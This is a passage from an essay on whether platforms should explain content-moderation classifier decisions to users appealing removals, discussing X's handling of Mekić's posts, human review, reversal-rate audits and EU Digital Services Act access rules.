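Platforms can make a good case that users need only the rule and a human review. The question in an appeal is whether the post broke the rule. A reviewer who reads the whole post can see that the woman is quoting her manager without knowing anything about the classifier. X corrected its mistake about Mekić this way. Explaining the classifier's output might do harm, since the available methods often give conflicting explanations, and a highlighted slur could lead a hurried reviewer to uphold the flag. It would also help people who want to get around the filter. The Amsterdam judges took that concern seriously when X could tie it to specific data, as it did with the timestamps.

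Critics can reply that an appeal is of little use if the user has to guess what to answer. A notice that a long post contains "hate speech" may leave its author with no idea which sentence led to the decision. The woman could spend her appeal explaining why she mentioned her religion, when the problem was the slur. And if the classifier *had* reacted to "Muslim", a notice that named only the rule would leave her, and probably the reviewer as well, unaware of the discrimination.

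A platform can easily address the first part of this objection without examining the model's internals. It can name the passage as well as the rule, and edit the passage to test whether it changed the decision. This would come close to what the Court of Justice described in the credit case, and it would tell the woman what to address in her appeal. It would also help some people evade the filter, so a platform might reasonably reserve it for appeals, where each request takes the user some effort. Deceptive bulk advertising is already exempt from Article 17.

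Discrimination by a classifier is hard to address through appeals, because users see only the decisions about their own posts. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why a post was removed would not show the user how the classifier treats other people's posts. Detecting discrimination requires comparing many decisions, and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives auditors, regulators and approved researchers the access to do so.

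Human review also depends on reviewers being free to disagree with the classifier. If they uphold almost everything it flagged, naming the rule and offering a review gives the user very little, with or without the model's reason. Platforms already have to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. A very low reversal rate could mean that the classifier is excellent or that nobody is really checking it, and an auditor could find out which by having independent people judge a random sample of the rejected complaints.

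Restoring a post doesn't fix the system that removed it. None of the orders in Mekić's cases required X to change its detection system, so the next person who criticises the same law in the same words could also disappear from search. The Commission, unlike Mekić, can use Article 40 to ask X how it tested the system on posts that discuss child abuse but contain no abuse material.
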